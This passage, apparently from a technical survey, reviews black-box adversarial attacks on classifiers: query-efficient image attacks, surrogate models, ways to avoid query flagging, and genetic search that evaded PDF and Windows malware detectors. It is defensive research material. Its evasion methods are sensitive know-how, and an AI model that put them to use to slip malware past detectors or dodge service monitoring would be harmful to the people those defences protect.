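An attacker who sees only the top class and its score must start from an image that the network already assigns to the target class. The attack then alternates between blending in the original image and raising the target class's score, while keeping that class ranked first.

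The label-only version computes a substitute score by adding random noise to the current image many times and counting how often the target class is still the top label. Each substitute score therefore takes many queries, and each gradient estimate requires many of these scores.

### Random search

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack for L∞ distance begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel rises or falls by the full permitted amount ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and resets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original. The attack uses one query to test each change, keeping it if the correct class's lead over the runner-up shrinks and undoing it otherwise.

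The squares initially cover 5% of the image, or 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries, they are about 13 pixels wide after the first 1,000.

The square shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image. A solid square of changed pixels fills many of these filters completely, whereas scattered pixels fill few. In a test on the image classifier ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent random signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square reduced it to 73.

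The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong class counted as a success, which makes the task much easier than the one in the previous table. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Distance limit | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | L∞ 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
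| VGG-16 | L∞ 0.05 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | L2 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 5 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | L2 5 | 99.2% | 377 | 109 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. L2 attacks take more queries partly because the pixels share one budget, so the attack must reduce the change in one part of the image before it can add more elsewhere.

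Random search can also beat gradient attacks on networks that mask their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes of up to 2.5 to attack a digit classifier that had been trained to resist L∞ changes. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 36%, while the Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 2.4% with 10,000 queries and no access to the weights.

Against strongly trained networks, the number of queries rises again. An attack brought another digit classifier's accuracy down to 92.58%, slightly below the best earlier result of 93.33%, with a limit of 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image.

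### Working from labels alone

Small changes to the original input rarely alter its label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begins with an input that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original.

At each step, the attack makes a random sideways move that doesn't change the distance to the original. If the class is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should land in the wrong class, so the attack shortens its moves when far fewer do.

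On ResNet-50, the attack's median squared distance was a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which use the network's weights. But Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that the attack initially needed over 100,000 queries to find such small changes reliably on ImageNet.

The Boundary Attack wastes information because it discards failed moves, although a failure also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes. Each round has three stages:

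- A binary search between the original and the current evading input finds a point almost on the boundary. If the two are 80 apart, 13 queries locate the boundary to within 0.01.
- The attack tries many tiny random moves from that point. It adds up the moves that land in the wrong class and subtracts those that land in the right one. The total points roughly straight across the boundary.
- The attack steps in that direction, deeper into the wrong class, and the next binary search brings it back to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

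The tiny moves in a round don't depend on each other, so the attacker can send them all at once. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next move, so the same number of queries takes longer.

SurFree, introduced in 2021, uses geometry instead of estimating a direction. It picks a random plane through the original and the current evading input, and searches along a semicircle whose diameter joins them. If the boundary is a straight line in that plane and passes through the evading input, the boundary's closest point to the original lies on the circle, because the lines from that point to the two inputs meet at a right angle. A binary search along the semicircle can therefore find the best point in the plane. Half of these semicircles curve immediately into the correct class, but the attacker can detect this with a query or two.

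### What the missing score adds

A label shows only whether the score rises or falls along a direction, and a score also shows by how much. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how well an estimate from signs alone matches the true gradient. If the attacker tests q perpendicular random directions out of d, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the two is:

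(1/d) · (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)

With exact slopes along the same directions, it would be q/d. For large q, the signs therefore give 2/π, or 64%, of that value, and the attacker can make up the difference by testing 57% more directions.

This is a small penalty compared with the 234-fold gap between 11,550 and 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Most of that gap probably came from using noise to approximate a score. Label-only attacks that work at the decision boundary don't need this approximation, but they still have to start far from the original input and find the boundary again after each step.

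The gap has since become much smaller, at least when any wrong class counts as success. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet using only labels, under the same L∞ limit of 0.05 as the Square Attack. They succeeded on all 200 images within 3,000 queries, with a mean of 180 and a median of 39. The Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a mean of 73 and a median of 11. Attacking without scores therefore seems to have required only about three times as many queries, though this ratio is approximate because the two experiments used different images.

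The attack by Liu and colleagues builds on RayS, a 2020 method that changes every value in the image by the same amount and searches only for the right signs. RayS flips the signs in a large block of the image, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. ADBA, a later version, compares two candidate flips directly, so it doesn't have to measure the exact distance to the boundary for each one. Liu and colleagues choose the starting signs from the image's frequency pattern, which takes no queries, and then flip patches that share a sign instead of blocks that cut across those patches.

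| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success within 50 queries | Within 500 | Within 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 70.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

These were the newest label-only figures for this task in January 2026. Larger networks can take more queries. Against a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the same attack succeeded on 67.5% of images within 500 queries but needed a limit of 40,000 to succeed on all of them.

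Average query counts can make a weak attack look efficient, because they usually leave out failed attacks. With a limit of 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 210 queries per success and RayS averaged 522. But HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images, while RayS succeeded on all of them. If each failed attack used its full 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump made about 19,000 queries for each evading input it found.

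HopSkipJump does better when the aim is a small L2 change. Xu and colleagues tested label-only attacks on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the attacks by the average L2 change after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
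| HopSkipJump | none | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| SurFree | none | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT | smaller search space | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT | one surrogate | 14.0 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Xu and colleagues' own methods, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. They use momentum, so each update also depends on earlier ones. The attacker tests a slightly different direction with a single query, by moving the same distance along it and checking whether the class is still wrong.

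No attack is best at every query budget. SurFree performs better than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but worse after 10,000. Reducing the search space, from 268,203 values to 9,408 for Inception-v4, improves ARS-OPT by far more than the lead that momentum gives it over HopSkipJump.

### Surrogates

An attacker who trains a surrogate does most of the computation before the first attack, and each later attack takes very little. The experiments in *ZOO* show this pattern. The surrogate attack in the table, the fast gradient sign method, took 5 milliseconds or less per image.

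| Images and goal | Surrogate training | Surrogate success rate | *ZOO* time per image | *ZOO* success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong class | 6.2 min | 40.6% | 1.4 min | 100% |
| Digits, chosen class | 6.2 min | 7.5% | 1.6 min | 98.9% |
| Small photos, any wrong class | 7.8 min | 76.1% | 3.4 min | 100% |
| Small photos, chosen class | 7.8 min | 11.5% | 4.0 min | 96.8% |

For a single digit, querying the target directly is faster and more reliable than using a surrogate. For 200 digits, the surrogate produces about 81 evading inputs in just over six minutes, while the direct attack produces 200 in 4.6 hours. The surrogate is therefore better for an attacker who needs many evading inputs but doesn't care which ones succeed. If one particular input has to reach one particular class, querying the target is usually better.

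These conditions favoured the surrogate because it had the same structure as the target and the attack could change each value by up to 0.4, which is plainly visible. A slower attack on the surrogate raised the success rate for chosen digit classes to 26.7%, still far below the rate for direct querying.

Training a surrogate for ImageNet takes far more computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that papers reporting fewer queries with surrogates leave this training out of the comparison. An attacker who can download a suitable trained network avoids most of that computation, but the network has to resemble the target closely enough for attacks to transfer.

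PARS-OPT reduces the harm done by a surrogate that matches the target poorly. It tests the surrogate's gradient direction on the target along with random directions, then weights each one according to the target's responses. A useless surrogate therefore wastes only a few queries per step.

The earlier table shows how much the match between the surrogate's architecture and the target's matters. Against Swin, a transformer, a surrogate based on the convolutional ResNet-50 reduced the average change after 2,000 queries from 41.9 to 29.3. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced it to 12.7.

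The advantage of using surrogates fades as the attacker gathers more information from the target itself. In attacks on Inception-v4 that had to produce a chosen class, ARS-OPT with a smaller search space and no surrogate reduced the average change to 7.4 after 20,000 queries. The same attack with two surrogates reduced it only to 8.3.

### Dividing queries between training and attack

A surrogate attack also needs queries if the target has to label the training data. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 queries and many inputs to get past the classifier. Attacks on the surrogate transfer 20% of the time after 100 training queries, 50% after 300 and 60% after 600. If the attacker uses each remaining query to submit one attack, the three plans yield 180, 350 and 240 evading inputs. Both too little and too much training reduce the yield considerably, and the attacker doesn't know the transfer rates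 in advance.

In *AMEBA* (Cazzaro, 2021), the attacker chooses whether to use the next query to train the surrogate or to submit an attack. The paper treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. AMEBA uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible rewards for each option, draws a random value from each range, and picks the option with the higher draw. It mostly picks the option that has worked better so far, but still tries the other while its value is uncertain.

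AMEBA can return to training after it has begun attacking, whereas the usual two-step attack switches only once. Cazzaro compared it with a two-step attack that knew the best moment to switch, which no real attacker would. At worst, AMEBA did almost as well as this ideal attack, and at best it found many evading inputs that the ideal attack missed. The targets included linear models, non-differentiable models and convolutional networks.

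Alternating is most useful when queries are scarce and the attacker has many inputs. An attacker with unlimited queries can train the surrogate until it stops improving, and one who already has a good surrogate doesn't need to use queries to train it.

### When some queries cost more than others

Two attacks with the same query count can expose the attacker to very different risks. A service may ignore queries that its content filter classifies as harmless but flag those classified as forbidden, and it may then suspend the account. Label-only attacks repeatedly cross the boundary between the two classes. According to Salmani and colleagues, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr found in 2024 that at least half of the queries in standard attacks are flagged.

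Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the binary search with one modelled on the egg-dropping puzzle, in which the solver must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. The attacker starts on the harmless side and moves towards the original in small steps until the filter flags a query. If the path has 1,000 possible positions, binary search needs about ten queries, five of which are flagged. The step-by-step search needs about 500 queries on average, but only one is flagged.

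An attack can make too many unflagged queries in order to avoid flagged ones. HopSkipJump adapted in this way makes around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Suppose a service allows 2,400 queries per account per day and suspends an account after ten flagged ones. The 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts suspended, while the million unflagged ones would use up more than 400 daily allowances.

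*Rewriting the Budget*, published in June 2025, instead lets the attacker choose a weight c, so that each flagged query counts as c unflagged ones. While binary search tests the middle of the remaining range, the new search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way in from the harmless side. It therefore takes larger steps than the cautious search and still rarely triggers a flag. For 1,000 positions and c = 100, the average total is equivalent to about 500 unflagged queries for binary search, 600 for the cautious search and 260 for the new one. With c = 1, the new search is the same as binary search.

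The direction estimate needs a similar correction, because about half of the tiny moves around a boundary point are flagged. Salmani and colleagues centre these moves slightly inside the harmless region, so fewer are flagged, and give each flagged answer more weight to compensate.

They applied both changes to existing attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the median L2 change for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The total budget was 150,000 units when c = 100 and 250,000 when c = 1,000. GeoDA and CGBA are other label-only attacks that estimate the boundary's direction. SurFree doesn't estimate this direction, so only its search changed.

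| Attack | c = 100, original | c = 100, adapted | c = 1,000, original | c = 1,000, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 5.13 | 3.68 | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.21 | 2.06 | 22.46 | 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 3.97 | 2.03 | 9.83 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 2.13 | 1.42 | 9.67 | 5.61 |

If half of its queries are flagged, an original attack can make about 3,000 queries at c = 100 but only about 500 at c = 1,000, which is why the changes in the fourth column are so large. Adapting the attacks generally made much less difference when c was 2 or 5.

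On ResNet-50, all four adapted attacks also beat the cautious version of HopSkipJump when a flagged query counted 10,000 or 100,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and even when only flagged queries counted. The cautious version replaced HopSkipJump's direction estimate with a less efficient one, while the adapted attacks kept their original estimates. The method for choosing how far to move the trials assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around each point, so the savings may be smaller for networks with sharply curved boundaries.

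## Genetic search against query-only classifiers

A slightly changed image is still an image, and query-only attacks on images rely on this. But one wrong change can stop a PDF file or a program from working. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's features also can't tell which changes would lower its score. Genetic search addresses both problems by trial and error, and requires only a way to make random changes and a way to compare the results.

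### The loop

A genetic search repeats a few steps:

1. Make a population of candidates, which are randomly changed copies of the original.
2. Submit each candidate to the classifier, run the validity test, and combine the results into a number called fitness.
3. Keep the fittest candidates and discard the rest (selection).
4. Optionally, combine parts of two survivors into a new candidate (crossover).
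5. Change the survivors at random (mutation) and return to step 2.

The search ends when a candidate evades the classifier and passes the validity test, or after a set number of generations.

Take the five-word spam filter again, with an email that contains "prize" and "transfer" and scores 2.5. The spammer starts with four candidates:

| Change | Score | Still advertises the prize |
|---|---|---|
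| Add "colleague" | 1.7 | yes |
| Add "invoice" | 1.3 | yes |
| Add "meeting" | 1.0 | yes |
| Remove "prize" | 0.5 | no |

The last candidate has the lowest score but is useless, so it gets the worst fitness. Selection keeps the second and third, and crossover produces an email with both "invoice" and "meeting", which scores −0.2 and gets through. Without crossover, the spammer has to rely on mutation. If each mutation adds or removes one of the five words at random, a copy of the "meeting" email has a one-in-five chance of gaining "invoice".

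The search never uses a gradient, so it works on anything the attacker can change and test. One run costs at most:

population × generations × (query + validity test)

This limits how long a run can take, but the run may still fail. The survivors can become so alike that further mutations produce no improvement, a problem called premature convergence.

### 500 PDF files on one desktop PC

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used genetic search against two detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFrate is a random forest whose score is the share of its trees that classify a file as malicious. Hidost is a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and its score measures how far a file is from the decision boundary. The attack, EvadeML, uses these scores but has no access to the models' internals.

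The researchers started with an archive of 10,980 malicious files and kept 500 that both detectors caught and that still worked in their test environment. Each population had 48 candidates, and each run lasted at most 20 generations. The search used mutation without crossover. Each object in a file had a 10% chance of mutating, which meant deleting it, replacing it or inserting another object after it.

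The validity test opened each candidate in a sandbox and checked that it made the same network requests as the original. A candidate that failed got the lowest possible fitness, and the search replaced it with the original file, the best candidate so far or the best one from the previous generation.

A single test can reject a candidate that works, because even an original's behaviour can vary between runs. When the researchers ran each original ten times, its most common behaviour appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half of them in the worst case.

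| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Files that evaded | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Total time | just under 6 days | about 2 days |
| Average time per file | 16 min | 5 min |
| Rounds of attack | 4 | 2 |
| Time spent outside the sandbox | 8.3% | 4.1% |

### Where the time went

The desktop PC ran 16 virtual machines in parallel and could test 1,000 files an hour, so each test occupied one virtual machine for about 58 seconds. A run that used all 48 × 20 = 960 candidates would take 58 minutes to test. A file that failed in one round went into the next, so four full rounds against PDFrate could take almost four hours.

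The averages were much lower. At 1,000 tests an hour, the average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate allows about 245 sandbox tests, or roughly five generations. The average of five minutes against Hidost allows about 80, fewer than two generations.

If the classifier and the mutation code had taken no time, the attack on PDFrate would have finished only 8.3% sooner. More virtual machines would have helped much more, because the tests within a generation are independent. But a generation can't start until the previous one finishes, so 20 generations take at least 19 minutes for a single file, however many machines the attacker has.

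EvadeML can't save sandbox time by testing only the candidates that evade the classifier, because its fitness score depends on the validity test. If it ignored validity, broken files with low classifier scores would survive and fill the population with useless descendants.

EvadeML saved time by storing each sequence of changes that had worked, along with the most promising sequence from each failed search, and trying them on later files. 72 sequences were enough to evade PDFrate with all 500 files, and one of them, consisting of a single change, worked on 155 files. Against Hidost, one sequence of 61 changes worked on 334 files.

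The averages of 16 and 5 minutes therefore apply to a batch, not to an attacker who has only one file and no earlier solutions to reuse. Xu and colleagues note that the time for an individual file depends mainly on its place in the queue, since later files benefit from earlier solutions.

Solutions can also carry over between classifiers. For 388 of the 500 files, changes that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker who began with Hidost would have had only 112 files left to work on for PDFrate. Changes that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files.

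### Why PDFrate took longer

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in these times mainly to the features, so the times are not good evidence that random forests are harder to evade than kernel machines. Hidost checks whether a file contains each of 6,087 structural elements, so deleting or inserting an object changes these features directly. The version of PDFrate they attacked uses 135 features, including counts, sizes and positions. One mutation can change many of these at once, and mutations can interfere with each other, so the search may need more mutations.

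*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) gives stronger evidence that the choice of features affects how easily a classifier can be evaded. Tong, Li and colleagues trained two support vector machines with the same kind of kernel and PDFrate's 135 features, one using the numerical values and the other using only whether each value was zero. EvadeML evaded the first on 98 of 100 test files and the second on none. Both were highly accurate on unaltered files.

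They also found a bug in EvadeML that passed the wrong feature values to the Hidost model. After they fixed it, 16% of the test files failed to evade, so the original 100% success rate and two-day running time probably overstate how easy that model is to evade.

Resistance to EvadeML doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. Tong and colleagues retrained several detectors on EvadeML's output until EvadeML rarely evaded them. Allowing it more generations then made little difference against the Hidost model. But MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add, still succeeded every time against most of the detectors they tested it on.

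### Searching with labels alone

EvadeML depends on scores, so Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding them might make the attack infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested this on the same 500 files, using versions of both detectors that returned only a label.

The EvadeHC attack measures progress by counting random changes to a malicious file. With enough changes, the file eventually stops working, and at some point the detector accepts it. If the detector accepts the file while it still works, the file is an evading input. Otherwise, the number of changes between the two events shows how close the attacker came.

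One file typically lost its malicious behaviour after 42 changes, but Hidost accepted it only after 60. A variant that loses the behaviour after 45 changes and is accepted after 50 would be a better place to continue the search. The labels alone don't show this difference, because Hidost rejects both starting files and both still behave maliciously.

Binary search finds each turning point in a sequence of 64 changes with six tests. This assumes that a broken file never starts working again and that the detector never rejects a file after accepting an earlier version. If either assumption fails for one sequence, it doesn't affect the others.

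EvadeHC generates 20 random sequences at a time and keeps the five with the most favourable gaps. It follows each of these three quarters of the way to the point where the file breaks, then starts new sequences from there. Dang and colleagues call this hill climbing, but it uses a population, mutation and selection, just as a genetic search without crossover does.

The attack evaded both detectors on all 500 files. Against PDFrate, most files needed no more than 494 queries and 1,237 sandbox tests. Against Hidost, the attack took up to 2,073 sandbox tests and an average of five minutes per file.

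EvadeML took the same average time against Hidost as EvadeHC, but on much less hardware. EvadeHC had nine servers that together could run about 18,000 sandbox tests an hour. On EvadeML's desktop PC, 2,073 tests would take about two hours.

The researchers also compared the attacks on stricter versions of the detectors, which flagged files at lower scores. Each attack could make at most 2,500 classifier queries per file, and EvadeML couldn't reuse earlier solutions. The last column gives results for a simpler attack that tries random sequences without building on the best ones.

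| Detector and threshold | EvadeHC (labels) | EvadeML (scores) | Random sequences (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

EvadeHC did at least as well as EvadeML without seeing any scores, so hiding scores doesn't prevent this kind of attack. But the comparison favours EvadeHC in one respect, because the limit applied only to classifier queries. EvadeML runs one sandbox test per query, whereas EvadeHC ran about 2.5 in the earlier PDFrate experiment. EvadeHC makes up for the missing scores with extra tests in the attacker's own sandbox, which the defender can't limit.

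Selection also saves a lot of time. Against the normal version of Hidost, EvadeHC took five minutes per file, while random sequences took 40 minutes with binary search and 6.7 hours without it.

### Avoiding the sandbox

An attacker can skip the validity test by using only changes known to preserve the program's behavior. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack, called GAMMA. It adds content that a Windows program never executes, which makes the file larger.

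GAMMA uses populations of ten, with both crossover and mutation. It minimises the classifier's score plus a penalty for each added byte. With a small penalty, the search evades more often but produces larger files.

The researchers attacked two detectors with 500 malicious programs. One was a boosted-tree model with 2,381 features, and the other was MalConv, a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. In a larger test without attacks, the boosted trees detected 95% of malicious programs and MalConv detected 69%. The table gives the results for the more effective of GAMMA's two versions against the boosted trees, with about 500 queries per program.

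| Size penalty | Boosted trees: still detected | Average size added | MalConv: still detected | Average size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| 10⁻³ | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

When the classifier returns only labels, the attack has no guidance until a candidate evades detection. It then tries to shrink the added content. After 30 queries, the boosted trees detected 31% of programs, and the attack had added an average of 1,080 KB. After 500 queries, these figures fell to 21% and 830 KB. MalConv detected 4% after both 30 and 500 queries, but the added size fell from 880 KB to 490 KB. Most of the later queries therefore went towards making the files smaller.

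Each query took about 0.6 seconds for the boosted trees and 0.9 seconds for MalConv, so 500 queries took roughly five to eight minutes. Testing every candidate in a sandbox would have added half an hour on the desktop PC used in the PDF experiment.

Demetrio and colleagues say that GAMMA can make 1,400 queries in the four minutes that an earlier sandbox-based attack needed for 100. By their own timings, it could make only about 260 to 400 in that time, which is about three or four times as fast as the earlier attack rather than 14 times.

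Skipping the sandbox shifts some of the work to an expert, who has to know the file format well enough to identify changes that can never break a program. The search can then use only those changes. They would not affect a detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour, since the behaviour stays the same.

### Detectors trained to resist the search

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks that provably resist certain changes to a PDF file. For example, most files are guaranteed to keep the same classification after any insertion or deletion within a single main branch of the file's structure. They then attacked the networks with an improved version of EvadeML that could make any change, including changes the proof does not cover.

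The researchers used the same population size and generation limit, and repeated the attack until all 495 test files evaded detection. The table shows the largest number of changes any file needed.

| Network | Training time | False alarms | Mutations | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | under 1 min | 0.07% | 2 | 133 |
| Retrained on evading inputs | 7 min | 0.15% | 6 | 252 |
| Ensemble that ignores parts of the file | 2 min | 0.26% | 7 | 300 |
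| Provably robust | 84 min | 0.56% | 43 | 475 |

Attacking each network took between three days and two weeks, or about 9 to 41 minutes per file. The number of mutations needed varied by a factor of more than 20, but the slowest attack took less than five times as long as the fastest. The number of mutations is therefore a poor predictor of search time.

One network resisted attack for much longer. Its training also covered insertions anywhere in the file, and it raised false alarms on 1.89% of harmless files. The researchers designed a new attack for this network and ran it for three weeks, but the network still detected 44% of the files. The search had converged prematurely, so a better one might have evaded the network more often.

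The researchers also tested a boosted-tree model in which adding features can never make a file look less malicious. EvadeML's usual mutations worked poorly against it because deletions that lowered the score often broke the file. Adding one new type of mutation designed for this weakness helped more than running the old search for longer, and it let the search evade the model on every file with at most ten feature changes.

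### Images

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies genetic search to images. Each candidate is the original image plus noise within a fixed L∞ distance. Crossover takes each pixel value from one of two parents, and on average takes more from the fitter one. The best candidate in each generation always survives.

The researchers compared it with ZOO, which estimates gradients by finite differences. Both attacks had to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

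| Images | ZOO success | ZOO median queries | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

GenAttack needed over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on the smaller images and about 236 times fewer on ImageNet. Part of the gap arises because ZOO also searches for the smallest L2 change, while GenAttack stops at the first evading input within its distance limit.

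Newer attacks that estimate gradients come much closer to GenAttack's query count. Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack took 25% fewer queries than the natural evolution strategies attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues themselves reported a median of 11,550 queries for the same network and distance limit, only about 4% more than GenAttack's median.

Much of GenAttack's efficiency on ImageNet comes from designing the noise as a smaller image, as ZOO does. GenAttack also reduces the mutation rate when progress stalls. Without these two features, its median query count rose from 11,081 to 97,493, far more than the gradient-based attack needed.

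A larger population needs more queries in total but fewer generations, which can shorten the wait because generations run one after another. The researchers found that six candidates gave a good balance. At that size, 11,081 queries take about 1,800 generations. EvadeML's 48 candidates and 20 generations suit an attacker who can run many slow tests at once.

Genetic search has a clearer advantage against defences that mask gradients. When a defence rounded the pixel values of ImageNet images, GenAttack succeeded 95% of the time with a median of 16,301 queries, while ZOO succeeded 8% of the time.

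Randomness takes more queries to overcome. Another defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, so the same input gets a different score each time. GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries for each candidate. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 70% of the time with a median of about 188,000 queries, even with three times the usual distance limit.

### Text

In attacks on text, the usual change is to replace a word with a similar one. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has ten possible replacements. An attacker could search in several ways:

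- **Greedy search with word ranking** removes each word in turn to see how much it affects the score, then tries replacements for the most important words first. This takes at most 20 + 200 = 220 queries.
- **Beam search** keeps several partly changed sentences at each step. If it keeps four, changing three words takes up to 200 + 800 + 800 = 1,800 queries.
- **Genetic search** with a population of 60 and 20 generations takes up to 1,200 queries.

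Greedy search can miss two replacements that work only together, since neither looks useful alone. The other methods can keep a sentence with only the first replacement long enough to find the second, but they use more queries.

Papers that propose a new search method often also change which replacements are allowed, so a higher success rate may not be due to the search. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods using the same permitted replacements and a range of query budgets. They recommended greedy search with word ranking when time is short or the text is long. Otherwise, they recommended beam search or particle swarm optimisation, and although the latter also uses a population, their recommendations did not include genetic search.

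### When genetic search is worth the cost

The best evidence for genetic search comes from the PDF experiments by Chen and colleagues. Besides running genetic searches, they attacked their models with faster methods that used the weights to calculate which features to change, then built real files with those features and tested them in a sandbox. The table compares the results of both approaches, including the genetic searches adapted to the last two models.

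| Model | Faster attack | Feature changes that evade | Real files that evade and still work | Genetic search: files that evade and still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | gradient | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Most robust network | gradient | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| Boosted trees that can't be fooled by additions | exact solver | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The faster attacks always found feature changes that evaded the model, but almost none led to a working file. The genetic searches took days or weeks, but they tested real files throughout, so the attacker could see which changes were possible. Knowing the model's weights is much less useful when the attacker can't write "the file still works" as a mathematical condition.

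Images rarely have this problem, so specialised searches can concentrate on finding the right pattern. The 2026 label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed a median of 39 queries. Its task was easier than GenAttack's because any wrong class counted, but there is still little reason to use a general genetic search when a method designed for images is available.

Genetic search is also poorly suited to services that penalise suspicious queries, the problem that Salmani and colleagues studied in 2025. Most candidates are recognisably malicious until the search succeeds. If 200 of the roughly 245 candidates per file in the PDFrate experiment triggered a flag, the attacker would lose 20 accounts for each file under the ten-flag limit from the earlier example. Xu and colleagues avoided this by running both detectors on their own computer, which an attacker can do only with a copy of the detector.

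## Can computing cost protect a classifier?

The genetic searches against PDF detectors took days or weeks, while a gradient attack on an image classifier takes a fraction of a second. Slowing attacks down works as a defence only if each hour of the defender's computing adds more than an hour to the attacker's, and for image classifiers it usually adds less.

### The two bills

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a neural network harder to fool. Before each weight update, the trainer attacks the training images with k steps of PGD, then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Each attack step takes another pair, so adversarial training needs about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

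Suppose the trainer goes through 50,000 images 200 times. The network needs 12 billion operations for each pair of passes, as in the earlier example, and the processor performs 10 trillion operations per second. The processor rents for $1 an hour, a price invented for this example.

| Task | Operations | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 h | $3.33 |
| Adversarial training, k = 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 37 h | $37 |
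| Attack on one image, 100 steps | 1.2 × 10¹² | 0.12 s | 0.003 cents |

The extra training takes as much computation as a million attacks. The defender trains only once, but attackers need more computation for every input, so the attackers of a heavily attacked classifier might together spend more on computing than its owner did. No single attacker would notice the expense, because each attack still costs a few thousandths of a cent.

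Adversarial training moves the evading inputs farther away, so more attacks fail, but it doesn't slow down the attack steps. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 67.8% accuracy, AutoAttack averaged 6,691 passes per image, or more than 20,000 per mistake. That is over 100 times as many as against the classifier that it always fooled, but still only about ten seconds of computing for a network of the size in the table.

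Ten seconds of computing barely hinders an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. If the attacker needs one particular image misclassified, there may be no evading input within the permitted distance, in which case more computing would not help.

An attack can take longer to compute than the defence takes to train when every attempt needs a slow validity test in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues' provably robust PDF network took 84 minutes to train, about as long as their genetic search spent on two to nine files. But an attacker who can do without the sandbox, as GAMMA does for Windows programs, avoids most of this computing time.

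### Training time against attack time

Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), turns this comparison into a score, the training time per example divided by the average time an attack takes to cause a mistake. Meyers estimates the attack time with survival analysis, a set of methods also used to study how long patients live and how long machine parts last. A score above 1 means that attacking one example takes less time than training on one.

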